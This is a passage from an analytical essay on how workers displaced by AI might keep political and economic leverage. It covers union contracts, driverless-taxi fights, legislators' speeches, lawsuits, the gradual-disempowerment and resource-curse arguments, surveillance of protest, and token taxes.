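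Goldman sees the clearest losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. As of June, it estimated that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. This evidence is consistent with total job losses in the low hundreds of thousands, in a labor force of about 170 million, but the true figure could be well below that. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman's economists think a larger wave of layoffs is delayed.

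### Unions that can still stop work

Workers whom employers still need have won the most concessions over AI. In 2023, Hollywood writers struck for 148 days and actors for 118, partly over AI, and both won limits on its use. In October 2024, dockworkers shut ports from Maine to Texas for three days, and their next contract kept a ban on fully automated terminals.

Studios wanted to avoid another strike like the one in 2023 when contracts came up for renewal, so the actors got new terms without striking. Their June 2026 contract requires an AI performer to bring "significant additional value" over a live actor or a digital capture of one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Union leaders expect this to keep AI actors rare. But the phrase is vague, and a producer could argue that an AI performer meets the requirement because it costs almost nothing.

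The writers settled for less. Studios agreed to tell the union when they license scripts for AI training, but did not agree to pay the writers. RedShark News (2026) suggests that the union gave up stronger AI terms to get $321 million for its health plan, which urgently needed the money. If so, members with a strong bargaining position still put health insurance ahead of protection from AI.

Journalists have relied more on many small agreements. Their union, the NewsGuild, has 85 to 90 contracts that mention AI, according to Allwork.Space (2026). Some contracts in journalism, entertainment and gaming make employers negotiate before introducing AI. Others limit the replacement of workers or require consent for a digital copy of someone. These clauses can be enforced. In 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken its contract by introducing AI tools without the notice it had promised.

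Las Vegas hotel workers won a union contract in 2023 that pays people who lose their jobs to technology $2,000 for each year they have worked. Someone with ten years' service would get $20,000. If a machine saved the hotel $50,000 a year, the hotel would recover that payment in less than five months, so the payment helps the worker much more than it deters the hotel.

DAIR's *Contract Language* describes a University of California, Berkeley, inventory of over 500 agreements, more than 175 of which had technology clauses. But about 130 million American workers have no union to negotiate such a clause, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). A union may also be too weak to win one. Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the university rejected a union's proposed clause and kept the right to use AI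 "in its sole discretion", though the union may raise concerns at a committee.

Federal policy has given unions another reason to bargain for protections. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports that union leaders criticized a White House proposal that Congress overturn state AI regulations. A contract clause would be harder for Congress to remove than a state rule, but it protects only the people the contract covers.

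### Drivers, call centers and tech workers

Taxi and ride-hailing drivers can strike too, but in a city with driverless taxis, their passengers would switch to those. They have mostly asked governments to keep driverless taxis out.

This has been difficult in California, where state agencies license driverless cars and cities have little say. In August 2023, state regulators let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides around the clock in San Francisco despite the city's objections. The Teamsters union persuaded the legislature to pass a bill requiring a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023 and vetoed a similar one in 2024. In Boston, the Teamsters backed a proposal in 2025 to require a human in every driverless taxi.

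Drivers did better in New York. In January 2026 Governor Hochul proposed allowing commercial driverless taxis outside New York City. Drivers' groups and transport unions opposed the plan, and she withdrew it the following month because it lacked support in the legislature. Like pensioners protecting Social Security, the drivers had the easier task of defending existing law, which still required a human at the wheel. The city's taxi drivers also had experience from 2021, when they won relief from the debts they had taken on to buy taxi permits after a fifteen-day hunger strike.

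Potential allies are divided over driverless cars. Disabled people have been important partners in other campaigns, but the National Federation of the Blind supports driverless cars because they would let blind people travel alone. A union that demands a human in every car may lose the sympathy of passengers whom drivers have refused to carry.

Some workers have gotten their employer to reverse an announced plan to replace them with AI. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a voice bot was reducing the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union took the case to the national labor tribunal and argued that calls were increasing. In August the bank apologized and let the workers keep their jobs. The union won largely because the bot could not yet do the work, so the same argument would not help people whose replacement worked well.

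Some tech workers build the systems that may replace them. Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech* describes more tech workers speaking out and joining unions. In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter against the company's rush to develop AI, most of them anonymously. Contractors who rated the answers of Google's AI had less protection. The firm that employed them laid off more than 200 in 2025, while some were trying to organize over pay and conditions. Some believed they had been training an AI system to do the rating.

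### Why people already laid off have not organized

People who have already lost their jobs to AI have done much less. By late 2026 they seem to have formed no sizable organization of their own, let alone one like the unemployed councils or the piqueteros.

The small number of people displaced by AI may be explanation enough. Richards found that movements of the unemployed grow and shrink with the unemployment rate, and American unemployment was 4.1 percent in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). In the government's survey, 66 percent of displaced workers who had held their old job for at least three years were working again by January 2026. If people displaced by AI find work at the same rate, about 70,000 of Goldman's 208,000 are still without a job, fewer than the number of members Britain's unemployed movement had in 1933.

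The hope of another job also gives people a reason to spend their time on applications instead of meetings. That hope may be less justified than it looks. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers displaced by AI take about five weeks longer to find a job, and that the new job is often exposed to AI too. People who lose two jobs this way might be more willing to organize than people who have lost one.

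Dispersal can only be part of the explanation. In 2020, jobless Americans across the country who had never shared a workplace met online through a group called Unemployed Action and lobbied Congress to keep paying an extra $600 a week in unemployment benefits. They all stood to lose the same payment on the same date. In Argentina, too, the suburban unemployed were dispersed until a benefit gave them a common demand. People displaced by AI have no such benefit to defend.

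Severance agreements are a weaker explanation. A laid-off worker often promises not to sue the company, and sometimes not to criticize it, in return for a payment. These promises could explain why few people campaign against their old employer, but they don't stop anyone from demanding better unemployment insurance from Congress. Many people laid off from ordinary jobs also get no severance.

A more serious obstacle is that displaced workers may not know whether AI is to blame. The knitters of Nottingham could see the frames and knew who owned them, but a copywriter whose company cites "market conditions" may never learn whether AI replaced her. The problem is worse for young people, because employers have mostly reduced hiring rather than laying people off. A graduate who got no interviews has no former employer or layoff date, and cannot tell whether the cause was AI, high interest rates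 or a better applicant. The people AI has harmed most may therefore not know that they belong to the group.

Low numbers and unclear blame are the explanations that best fit the evidence, and both could change. For example, if a company closed a call center and named AI as the reason, several hundred people in one town would have the same grievance on the same day.

### Votes and sympathy

People displaced by AI are also too few to decide many elections by themselves. If 208,000 people were spread evenly across the 435 U.S. House districts, each district would have about 480. That could matter in a very close race, such as the California seat that a Democrat won by 187 votes in 2024, but only if nearly all of them voted the same way because of AI.

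People who fear losing their jobs are a far larger group. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71 percent of Americans said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. It is less clear how that concern would affect their votes. Data center measures have given voters a way to oppose AI companies, but mostly over bills, water and land.

The best evidence on voting concerns industrial robots. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and two coauthors found that Donald Trump gained more votes in 2016 in places where robots had spread more. They estimated that he would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if robot use had not grown in the preceding years. European studies have repeatedly linked exposure to automation with support for the radical right. These voters moved toward parties that often did not offer them larger benefits, so politicians may win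 displaced workers' votes without giving them money. But robots were concentrated in factory towns, and office workers in large cities may react differently to AI.

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) examined the reaction to AI in a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind supported the research. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to see the political system as "rigged". The link was strongest among people who valued their work for its purpose, company or status rather than mainly for the pay. The survey cannot show that fear of AI caused the pessimism, because gloomy people may expect the worst from both AI and politics.

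Jacobs also asked what share of their salary people would need as a guaranteed income to leave their job. One in five would not leave even for 120 percent. People who felt more threatened by AI asked for two to four percentage points less for each standard deviation of perceived threat (roughly the difference between an average worker and a fairly worried one). If fear causes people to ask for less, a government or company could settle more cheaply with workers who expect to lose their jobs.

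Voters would probably regard people displaced by AI as deserving help, at least at first. In an experiment published in 2014, Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen described a welfare recipient to Danes and Americans. When they said he had always worked, had been injured and wanted to work again, support for his benefits was almost the same in both countries, despite their very different welfare systems. A translator replaced by software has a similar story. Sympathy for her could fade if she stays out of work for years and people begin to doubt that she is looking for a job.

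Sympathy for displaced workers does not always lead to support for paying them. The economists Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik (2020) asked Americans what the government should do about layoffs with various causes. Most kinds of layoff sharply increased support for government action, but respondents tended to prefer import restrictions to compensating the workers. Demand for import restrictions rose even when new technology caused the layoffs, though restricting imports would do little to prevent them.

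### Legislators rarely discuss compensation

Legislators show even less interest in paying displaced workers. Chueri and Törnberg (*Meeting the Coming Wave*, 2026) searched 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for passages on AI and work, then used a language model to sort the proposed responses into four types.

| Response | Examples | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
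| Enabling and investing in AI | Infrastructure, help for companies that adopt AI | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting AI | Safeguards, moratoriums, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, courses in using AI | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income | 2.3% |

Conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties mostly described AI as an opportunity. So did radical-right parties, even though workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for them. Social democrats saw both a threat and an opportunity but leaned toward adoption. The radical left most clearly favored restriction. The little talk of compensation came almost entirely from the left.

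These figures measure what legislators say, and a parliament can raise unemployment benefits without mentioning AI. Speeches about AI and work made up less than 1 percent of the total even in 2026, so positions may change when more people lose their jobs. For now, a group that demands limits on AI will find many more allies in parliament than one that demands money. This helps drivers who want to keep driverless taxis out, but not people who have already lost their jobs.

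### What governments and companies have offered

American workers displaced by AI have received many proposals and very little money:

- Retraining. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 told the Labor Department to use existing funds, where appropriate, to retrain people displaced by AI. Since July 2026, federal grants for low-income students have also covered some job courses as short as eight weeks.
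- Stronger unemployment insurance. In September 2025 Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund, paid for by AI companies, that would support displaced workers and retraining.
- Taxes on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a robot tax. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested a tax on AI companies' revenue.
- Public shares in AI wealth. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026 that would give citizens a stake in the growth AI produces.
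- Better information. Besides New York's form, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make large companies report AI-related layoffs every quarter, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025).

The retraining provisions and New York's form took effect, but the taxes and the wealth fund seem to have remained proposals in late 2026. Chueri and Törnberg cite earlier research in which workers at risk from automation tended to support compensation, but not necessarily policies such as retraining.

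Displaced workers did not organize to win any of this. Colleges and employers had lobbied for years for grants for short courses. Kelly, Sanders, Hawley and Warner were responding to voters' worries, or expected to have to. The AI companies have their own interest in this, because a public that expects a share of the profits may be less eager to restrict them. Their proposals also cost them nothing until a legislature acts. The city officials Lipsky described gained time in much the same way by commissioning a study.

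Congress once offered more to workers who lost jobs to imports. In 1962 it created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which gave them extra income support and retraining. President Kennedy wanted the unions to support lower tariffs, and the program was part of what he offered in return. The unions could bargain because they made the demand before the tariffs fell, while most of their members still had jobs. Workers displaced by technology alone never qualified, and the program stopped accepting new applicants in 2022.

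### Suing to stop development

A lawsuit avoids many of these problems because it needs neither a crowd nor a sympathetic legislature. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that month that the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

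California's unfair competition law normally requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property because of an unfair practice. In 2023, the state's Supreme Court ruled that an organization can meet this test if it had to divert staff time to counter the practice. That makes it easier for nonprofits to sue, but the law does not provide damages. A court can order a company to stop the practice or to return what it took from the plaintiffs. An illustrator who lost her income to AI could therefore win a delay through such a case, but she probably could not recover her lost wages.

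The authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books made a demand that the company could meet with a payment. Public Citizen and its allies are asking the companies to stop developing their most important products. That makes C very large in the decision rule, so the companies will almost certainly fight the case unless they think a judge is likely to grant the order. Even a 1 percent chance of an order that would cost a company $50 billion is an expected loss of $500 million, which would justify a very large legal budget.

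## Whether advanced AI would remove the remaining leverage

Public Citizen's lawsuit can stop an AI company only if officials enforce the judge's order. Votes, building permits and legal claims also depend on a government that still has to answer to its people. Some researchers fear that advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most paid work at least as well as people and more cheaply, would remove much of the reason governments have to listen to them. Displaced workers would then lose much of this leverage as well as the ability to strike.

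### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their governments and economies without any AI system seizing power. Their argument about governments has five steps:

1. A government needs people to do the country's work, pay taxes and serve in the army and police.
2. This gives it a reason to educate people, protect them and listen to them, on top of any pressure from elections.
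3. AI could do the work and run much of the bureaucracy. Taxes on AI could replace taxes on wages, and machines could replace many soldiers and police.
4. A government that relied on AI for all this would lose less by neglecting its people. Competition with other countries would push it to rely on AI anyway.
5. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly depend on AI to advise them and write laws, and voters would struggle to follow or challenge the results.

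Some writers call the outcome an "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, which is the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people badly. A rentier state, funded mainly by such a resource rather than by taxes on its people's work, can grow rich while most of them stay poor. These writers expect AI to have a stronger effect, because an oil state still needs some workers and its oil may run out.

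People would have fewer ways to raise E, the cost of enduring a campaign, and machines would lower R, the cost of repressing it. Under the decision rule, the target would then concede only if C, the cost of conceding, fell even further. That is possible, because a much richer economy could support everyone with a small share of its output.

Companies would also have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 percent of American output goes to workers and that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Each company decides separately whether to automate, which weakens the common argument that companies cannot automate every job because nobody would be left to buy their products. If a retailer saves $50 million a year by replacing its staff, and those people had spent $1 million a year in its shops, it is still better off. Retailers as a group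 might want the government to give people money to spend, but no single retailer gains by employing people just to keep them as customers.

### Soldiers and taxpayers

Military service is the easiest part of the argument to check, because some governments stopped requiring it long ago. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for motivated armies helped push states to extend political rights. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended the draft in 1973, yet neither country took the vote away from people it no longer drafted. But both still needed those people's work and taxes, so these cases do not show what happens when a government no longer needs people's work, taxes or military service.

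Taxes on work matter far more to modern governments. Payroll taxes supply about a third of US federal revenue, and individual income taxes, which fall mostly on wages, supply about half. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of national output:

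(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as tax rates rise. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5 percent of output when capital gets 40 percent of income, but only about 9 percent when capital gets 90 percent. A government in that position would have to cut spending drastically or tax AI companies and other owners of capital. If it taxed them heavily, it would start to resemble a rentier state.

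### What oil money does to governments

*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a review of research on rentier states, found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power and increases some kinds of corruption. The usual explanation is that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged this finding. They pointed out that oil-rich countries may differ from others in lasting ways that also affect their politics, so they examined how each country's politics changed as its resource income rose or fell, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no general tendency for resources to hold back democracy.

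Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person each year became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. With a threshold of $500 per person, their rate was five times as high.

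Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalized the industry or negotiated better terms, mostly in the 1970s. This explanation fits the theory well, since oil can free a ruler from taxpayers only if the ruler gets the money. But a wave of democratization also reached Latin America and eastern Europe after 1980, and few countries there had much oil, so geography may account for part of the gap.

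If AI companies avoid most taxes, governments will be short of money and may have to keep taxing whoever still works. Governments will resemble rentier states more closely if they succeed in taxing AI.

Most of this evidence comes from dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, so it is a much weaker guide to whether an established democracy would decay. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969. It has remained one and has saved much of its oil money in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per resident. In a 2019 study, the economists Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most of the countries they examined became less democratic after large oil discoveries, but those that were already strongly democratic did not.

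Norway is a good reason to doubt that resource money inevitably corrupts a government. It is a weaker guide to advanced AI, because Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources. Like every other country so far, it also needs many of its people to work, including in its hospitals, schools and army.

### Why Oman built schools and Equatorial Guinea did not

Some dictatorships with oil have spent generously on their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money.

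Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear among Oman's rulers, who faced a rebel movement seeking to overthrow them in the 1960s and 1970s and used public services to draw support away from it. Eibl and Hertog also tested this explanation on countries around the world. In oil-rich states where an organized movement tried to take over the central government, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in oil-rich states without such a threat. Health care and education were also more equal, though the evidence on primary schooling was mixed. They found no similar effect from separatist movements or in countries without oil.

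Oil made these concessions easier because a ruler could pay for both soldiers and schools without taxing rich supporters. But oil states that faced no such threat tended to be less generous. This counts against the hope that governments will share the wealth from AI simply because they can afford to. Eibl and Hertog expect isolated protests and riots to have little lasting effect, since rulers respond mainly to movements with a permanent organization.

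Governments do not always reward the people whose work they need. In Gulf monarchies such as Qatar and Kuwait, foreigners do most of the private-sector work but have few political rights and face deportation if they cause trouble. Citizens get public jobs and generous benefits, even though the economy depends much less on their work. To have leverage, workers must be able to organize as well as be useful, and a government may have other reasons to pay people whose work it hardly needs.

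### Protest movements with and without workers

If governments listen to people because they need their work, protest movements that include workers should win more often. In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) collected data on who made up opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers were more likely to lead to democracy, even after accounting for other explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed.

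In a summary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Dahlum and colleagues contrast Tunisia's 2011 uprising, which had the backing of organized labor and led to a peaceful transition, with Egypt's the same year, which drew mainly on middle-class professionals. They add that protests led by peasants rarely produced democratic reforms. Peasants grew everyone's food, so doing essential work was evidently not enough to win such reforms. Factory workers were also concentrated in cities, where they could organize and stop work together.

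Butcher, Gray and Mitchell (2017) found in *Striking it Free?* that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to succeed, and more likely to lead to democracy afterwards, when national trade unions took part. Larger campaigns were also more likely to succeed in the short term, but size did not reliably predict whether democracy followed. A large campaign by displaced workers might therefore win promises from a government but be unable to enforce them later.

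Butcher and colleagues think unions help campaigns because their members belong to networks that the state partly depends on, and because their local branches help campaigns survive setbacks. Advanced AI would remove most of the first advantage. People without jobs could still build local branches, although the unemployed movements of the 1930s had great trouble keeping members. Unions may also tend to join campaigns that already look likely to win, which would make their contribution seem larger than it was.

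Protest has become less successful even without advanced AI. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth studies campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* counts 325 mainly nonviolent and 303 armed campaigns since 1900. Chenoweth says in Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance* that about half of the nonviolent campaigns in the original data succeeded, but only 33 percent did in the eight years to 2017. The success rate of violent campaigns fell from 27 to 10 percent. According to a later version of the data, described in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, the decline in nonviolent success began in 2001.

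Nonviolent campaigns may succeed less often now partly because governments have learned how to respond to them. According to Peace Science Digest, governments have used lethal violence against 92 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007, up from 80 percent before. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* attributes the decline in success partly to smaller campaigns. The number of nonviolent campaigns also reached a record in the 2010s, so the success rate may have fallen partly because more weak movements were trying. Tactics may matter too, since Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that strikes and boycotts often weaken a regime more than huge demonstrations do. People without jobs or much money would have to rely on demonstrations.

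Researchers disagree about how far to trust this work. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) reexamines the book that made Chenoweth's findings famous and concludes that it misreported some results. Another version of the critique, *Is Peaceful Resistance Really Better?* (Holbein and Crabtree, 2026), says that the data do not clearly show that nonviolent campaigns are much more effective than violent ones. This criticism concerns the comparison between the two kinds of campaign, so it does not overturn the finding that success has declined, but it is a reason not to put much weight on exact percentages.

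### Cameras that recognize protesters

China offers the best evidence so far on whether AI helps a government prevent protest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched records of local unrest with police purchases of facial recognition. The data included 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly three million government contracts of all kinds, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*.

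Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest in their area. To test whether it worked, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, as Wasow did for the riots of 1968. Comparing places with and without the technology would have been misleading, because police bought it where they expected trouble. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, weather that usually encourages unrest should have less effect where police have bought more of the technology.

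When an area's police had one standard deviation more facial recognition technology, the effect of weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. With a similar increase in facial recognition and high-resolution cameras combined, the effect fell by at least half. AI bought by other government departments made no clear difference, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect better-run local governments.

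The study estimates a reduction of a quarter, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. The study also relies on reports of unrest, which Chinese censors may suppress, although the results were similar for different kinds of event. Beraja and colleagues say that China does not owe its political stability mainly to AI.

The study also found that police demand helped the technology improve. Two years after winning its first police contract in an area with a lot of recent unrest, a company was producing about 49 percent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Protest therefore led to purchases that made later protest harder, in China and perhaps in the countries that bought the exported software.

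AI might also make it harder for people to know that others share their anger. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) models a revolt that people join only if they expect others to join. A broadcast or a crowded square shows everyone the same thing at once, but personalized media can leave a million people angry without knowing that others are too. This result is theoretical, and there is evidence against it. Israelis organized their cottage cheese boycott on Facebook, and Unemployed Action brought jobless strangers together online.

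### Machines that cannot refuse an order

Police officers still have to act on what facial recognition finds. Beraja and colleagues report that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and that desk workers made up a larger share of the new recruits. Replacing the officers who make arrests would be a much bigger change, because rulers have always needed other people to use force for them.

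In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament, which a crowd was defending. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Milder reluctance helped several groups that could not strike. Many marshals in New York disliked evicting destitute families, and officials in San Francisco did not want to carry disabled people out of a federal building.

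Suppose an order to fire on a crowd has to pass through five commanders, each with a one in ten chance of refusing. The chance that all five obey is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. If a single operator can carry out the order with armed machines, the chance of obedience rises to 90 percent. A leader who controls the machines personally does not have to persuade anyone. The real difference could be larger, because one commander's refusal often encourages others.

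Soldiers also have families living among the people they might have to shoot, so a government that mistreats the public risks losing its army. Kulveit and colleagues regard this risk as a check on power separate from soldiers' refusal of a particular order, and replacing soldiers with machines would weaken both checks.

Other people could still refuse, at least for a while, because engineers have to build and maintain the machines. Companies can also turn down contracts, as Anthropic did over surveillance and autonomous weapons, but OpenAI's military deal soon afterwards shows how easily a government can replace one reluctant supplier. Designers could also build machines that refuse unlawful orders. That would protect people only if someone other than the ruler decided which orders were lawful and could check that nobody had altered the machines.

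Nobody has tested this part of the argument, because no government can yet replace most of its soldiers and police with AI. If one could, that would matter more to displaced workers than the loss of taxes, because the fear of overthrow seems to have made rulers such as Oman's share their wealth.

### Laws and voters that remain

Rights can persist after a government's incentives change because judges follow precedents, officials follow rules, and politicians who cancel an election risk resistance from people who benefit from the existing system. Pensioners can keep their benefits by voting long after they stop working, though they have help from relatives who still have jobs.

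Rich countries also differ greatly in how much they redistribute. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. Ova compares three countries before and after taxes and benefits, using figures for 2019:

| Country | Before taxes and benefits | After taxes and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.505 | 0.395 |
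| United Kingdom | 0.508 | 0.366 |
| Finland | 0.512 | 0.273 |

Differences in pension systems explain some of the similarity in the first column. Still, the table fits poorly with Ova's own theory that elites redistribute only as much as they must to prevent a revolution. Finland redistributes about twice as much as the United States by this measure, but its risk of revolution is almost certainly not twice as high. Elections, unions and public expectations must explain much of the gap.

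The comparison shows that governments with similar economic incentives can treat people very differently. But all three governments still depend on people's work, so it is not evidence that these institutions would survive without that dependence. A country that begins the transition with strong courts, honest elections and generous benefits would probably keep them longer than one that has to create them while the transition is under way.

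### Cheap concessions and divided elites

Advanced AI could make generosity much cheaper relative to the size of the economy. Paying each of 270 million American adults $20,000 a year would cost $5.4 trillion, which is 18 percent of a $30 trillion economy but only 3.6 percent of a $150 trillion one. Some leaders would pay 3.6 percent because they believe it is right or want to be popular, even if nobody could force them to.

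But a low cost helps only if the government would lose more by refusing. Under the decision rule, a government that loses nothing by ignoring people will not pay even 3.6 percent, unless it values their welfare for its own sake. The money would also have other uses. Kulveit and colleagues warn that governments and companies could feel pressure to put ever more land and energy into AI, which could make food and housing too expensive even for people whose incomes had risen.

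Elites may also need ordinary people as allies against rival elites. The Whigs gained from the demand for reform in 1831 because they were competing with the Tories. Today's AI companies also compete with each other, and shops and landlords benefit when people can pay them. A party that expects to lose an election has good reason to promise money to displaced workers, as long as it has to accept the result.

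This reply is much weaker in a dictatorship. Eibl and Hertog expect quarrels within a ruling elite to do little for the public, since the winners can settle them by sharing money among a few rivals. Divided elites help ordinary people when the rivals need many supporters, as they must to win elections.

### Who would own the machines

People who own shares in AI companies or computing equipment would not depend entirely on benefits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) explains why ownership would matter more than wages. In its model, production needs both physical capital and thinking, and either people or AI can do the thinking. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, the supply of thinking grows quickly and physical capital, including computers and robots, becomes the scarce input. The share of income going to the owners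 of that capital gradually approaches 100 percent.

Capital is distributed much less evenly than the ability to do mental work. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for the ownership of shares in American companies. In an invented example, an economy grows fivefold while wages shrink. The poorer half of the population earns 20 percent of all wages and owns 3 percent of all capital throughout.

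| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | $100 | $500 |
| Total wages | $60 | $25 |
| Total income from capital | $40 | $475 |
| Poorer half's wages | $12 | $5 |
| Poorer half's income from capital | $1.20 | $14.25 |
| Poorer half's total | $13.20 | $19.25 |
| Poorer half's share of all income | 13.2% | 3.9% |

The poorer half ends up with more money but a much smaller share. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people can live better while losing influence over what the economy produces. But many people in the poorer half would own nothing and would lose their wages.

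Growiec and colleagues conclude that lasting reductions in inequality would have to come from policies that target capital. Governments could give everyone a stake in capital ("universal basic capital") or tax it to pay everyone an income. Either would make people less dependent on wages. But owners would still need courts to protect their property, so ownership cannot replace a government that answers to the public.

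### A tax on AI before governments stop needing one

If leverage is going to fade, people would do better to use it early, as American unions did when they won Trade Adjustment Assistance. Suppose workers can impose costs of $10 billion a year on a government, but that amount falls by a fifth each year. Meeting their demand would cost the government $5 billion a year. After three years, the workers can still impose about $5.1 billion a year, so the government concedes. After four years, they can impose only about $4.1 billion, so it refuses.

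Irwin and colleagues make this case for a token tax. AI language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and companies often charge by the token. A government would add a percentage to the price of using a model. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that billed $1 would pay 10 cents. The country where people use the AI would collect the tax, even if the company and its computers were elsewhere.

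An AI company could underreport its tokens, so the companies that rent out the computers would check the count without looking inside the model. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on typical use and, as a last resort, inspect the system itself. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, that people can run models on their own computers, and that countries with powerful AI industries could try to block the tax.

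They want governments to pass such a tax "preemptively", before governments lose the incentive to help their citizens. They overstate part of their case by writing that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly untrue of the last two. Their more basic point, that an industry is easier to tax before it dominates the economy, does not depend on that claim.

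A weakness that matters more to displaced workers is that the proposal would tax AI only when a final consumer uses it. Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales between businesses to avoid discouraging investment, so an employer that replaced its bookkeepers with AI would pay no token tax on that use. Yet they present robot taxes as a way to stop the tax system from favoring machines over workers.

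The tax would also raise little at first. If consumers supply 60 percent of OpenAI's 2026 revenue target of $30 billion, a 10 percent tax on their payments would bring in $1.8 billion worldwide. That is about 0.04 percent of what the US government collects each year. Raising so little makes the tax easier to pass, and only a government that still wanted to would raise the rate later.

### Can people keep what they win?

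A government that would no longer pass a law to help people may no longer want to keep one. Acemoglu and Robinson's model describes the same problem of broken promises. In the earlier example, the government that conceded in the third year would save money by reversing itself in the fourth, unless repeal harmed the government in other ways. Acting early therefore helps most when the concession itself makes repeal damaging to the government.

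A token tax does not do this if the money simply goes to the treasury. It could make the government depend more on AI companies and less on its people, as in a rentier state. Regular payments to everyone would give millions of voters a reason to defend the tax. Eibl and Hertog likewise expect welfare programs in oil states to last once they exist, because cutting them would give opponents an issue they could use to mobilize people.

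Alaska shows the limits of this protection. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to about $1,000, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. The dividend survived, but residents could not prevent the cut, even though they could vote and almost all of them received the payment.

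Giving people shares of their own would be harder to reverse, since a government would have to take away private property. But people can sell their shares. In 1992, Russia began giving its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many poor people sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash, and a small group came to own much of the country's industry. A fund whose shares nobody can sell would prevent that, but politicians could cut its payments, as they did in Alaska.
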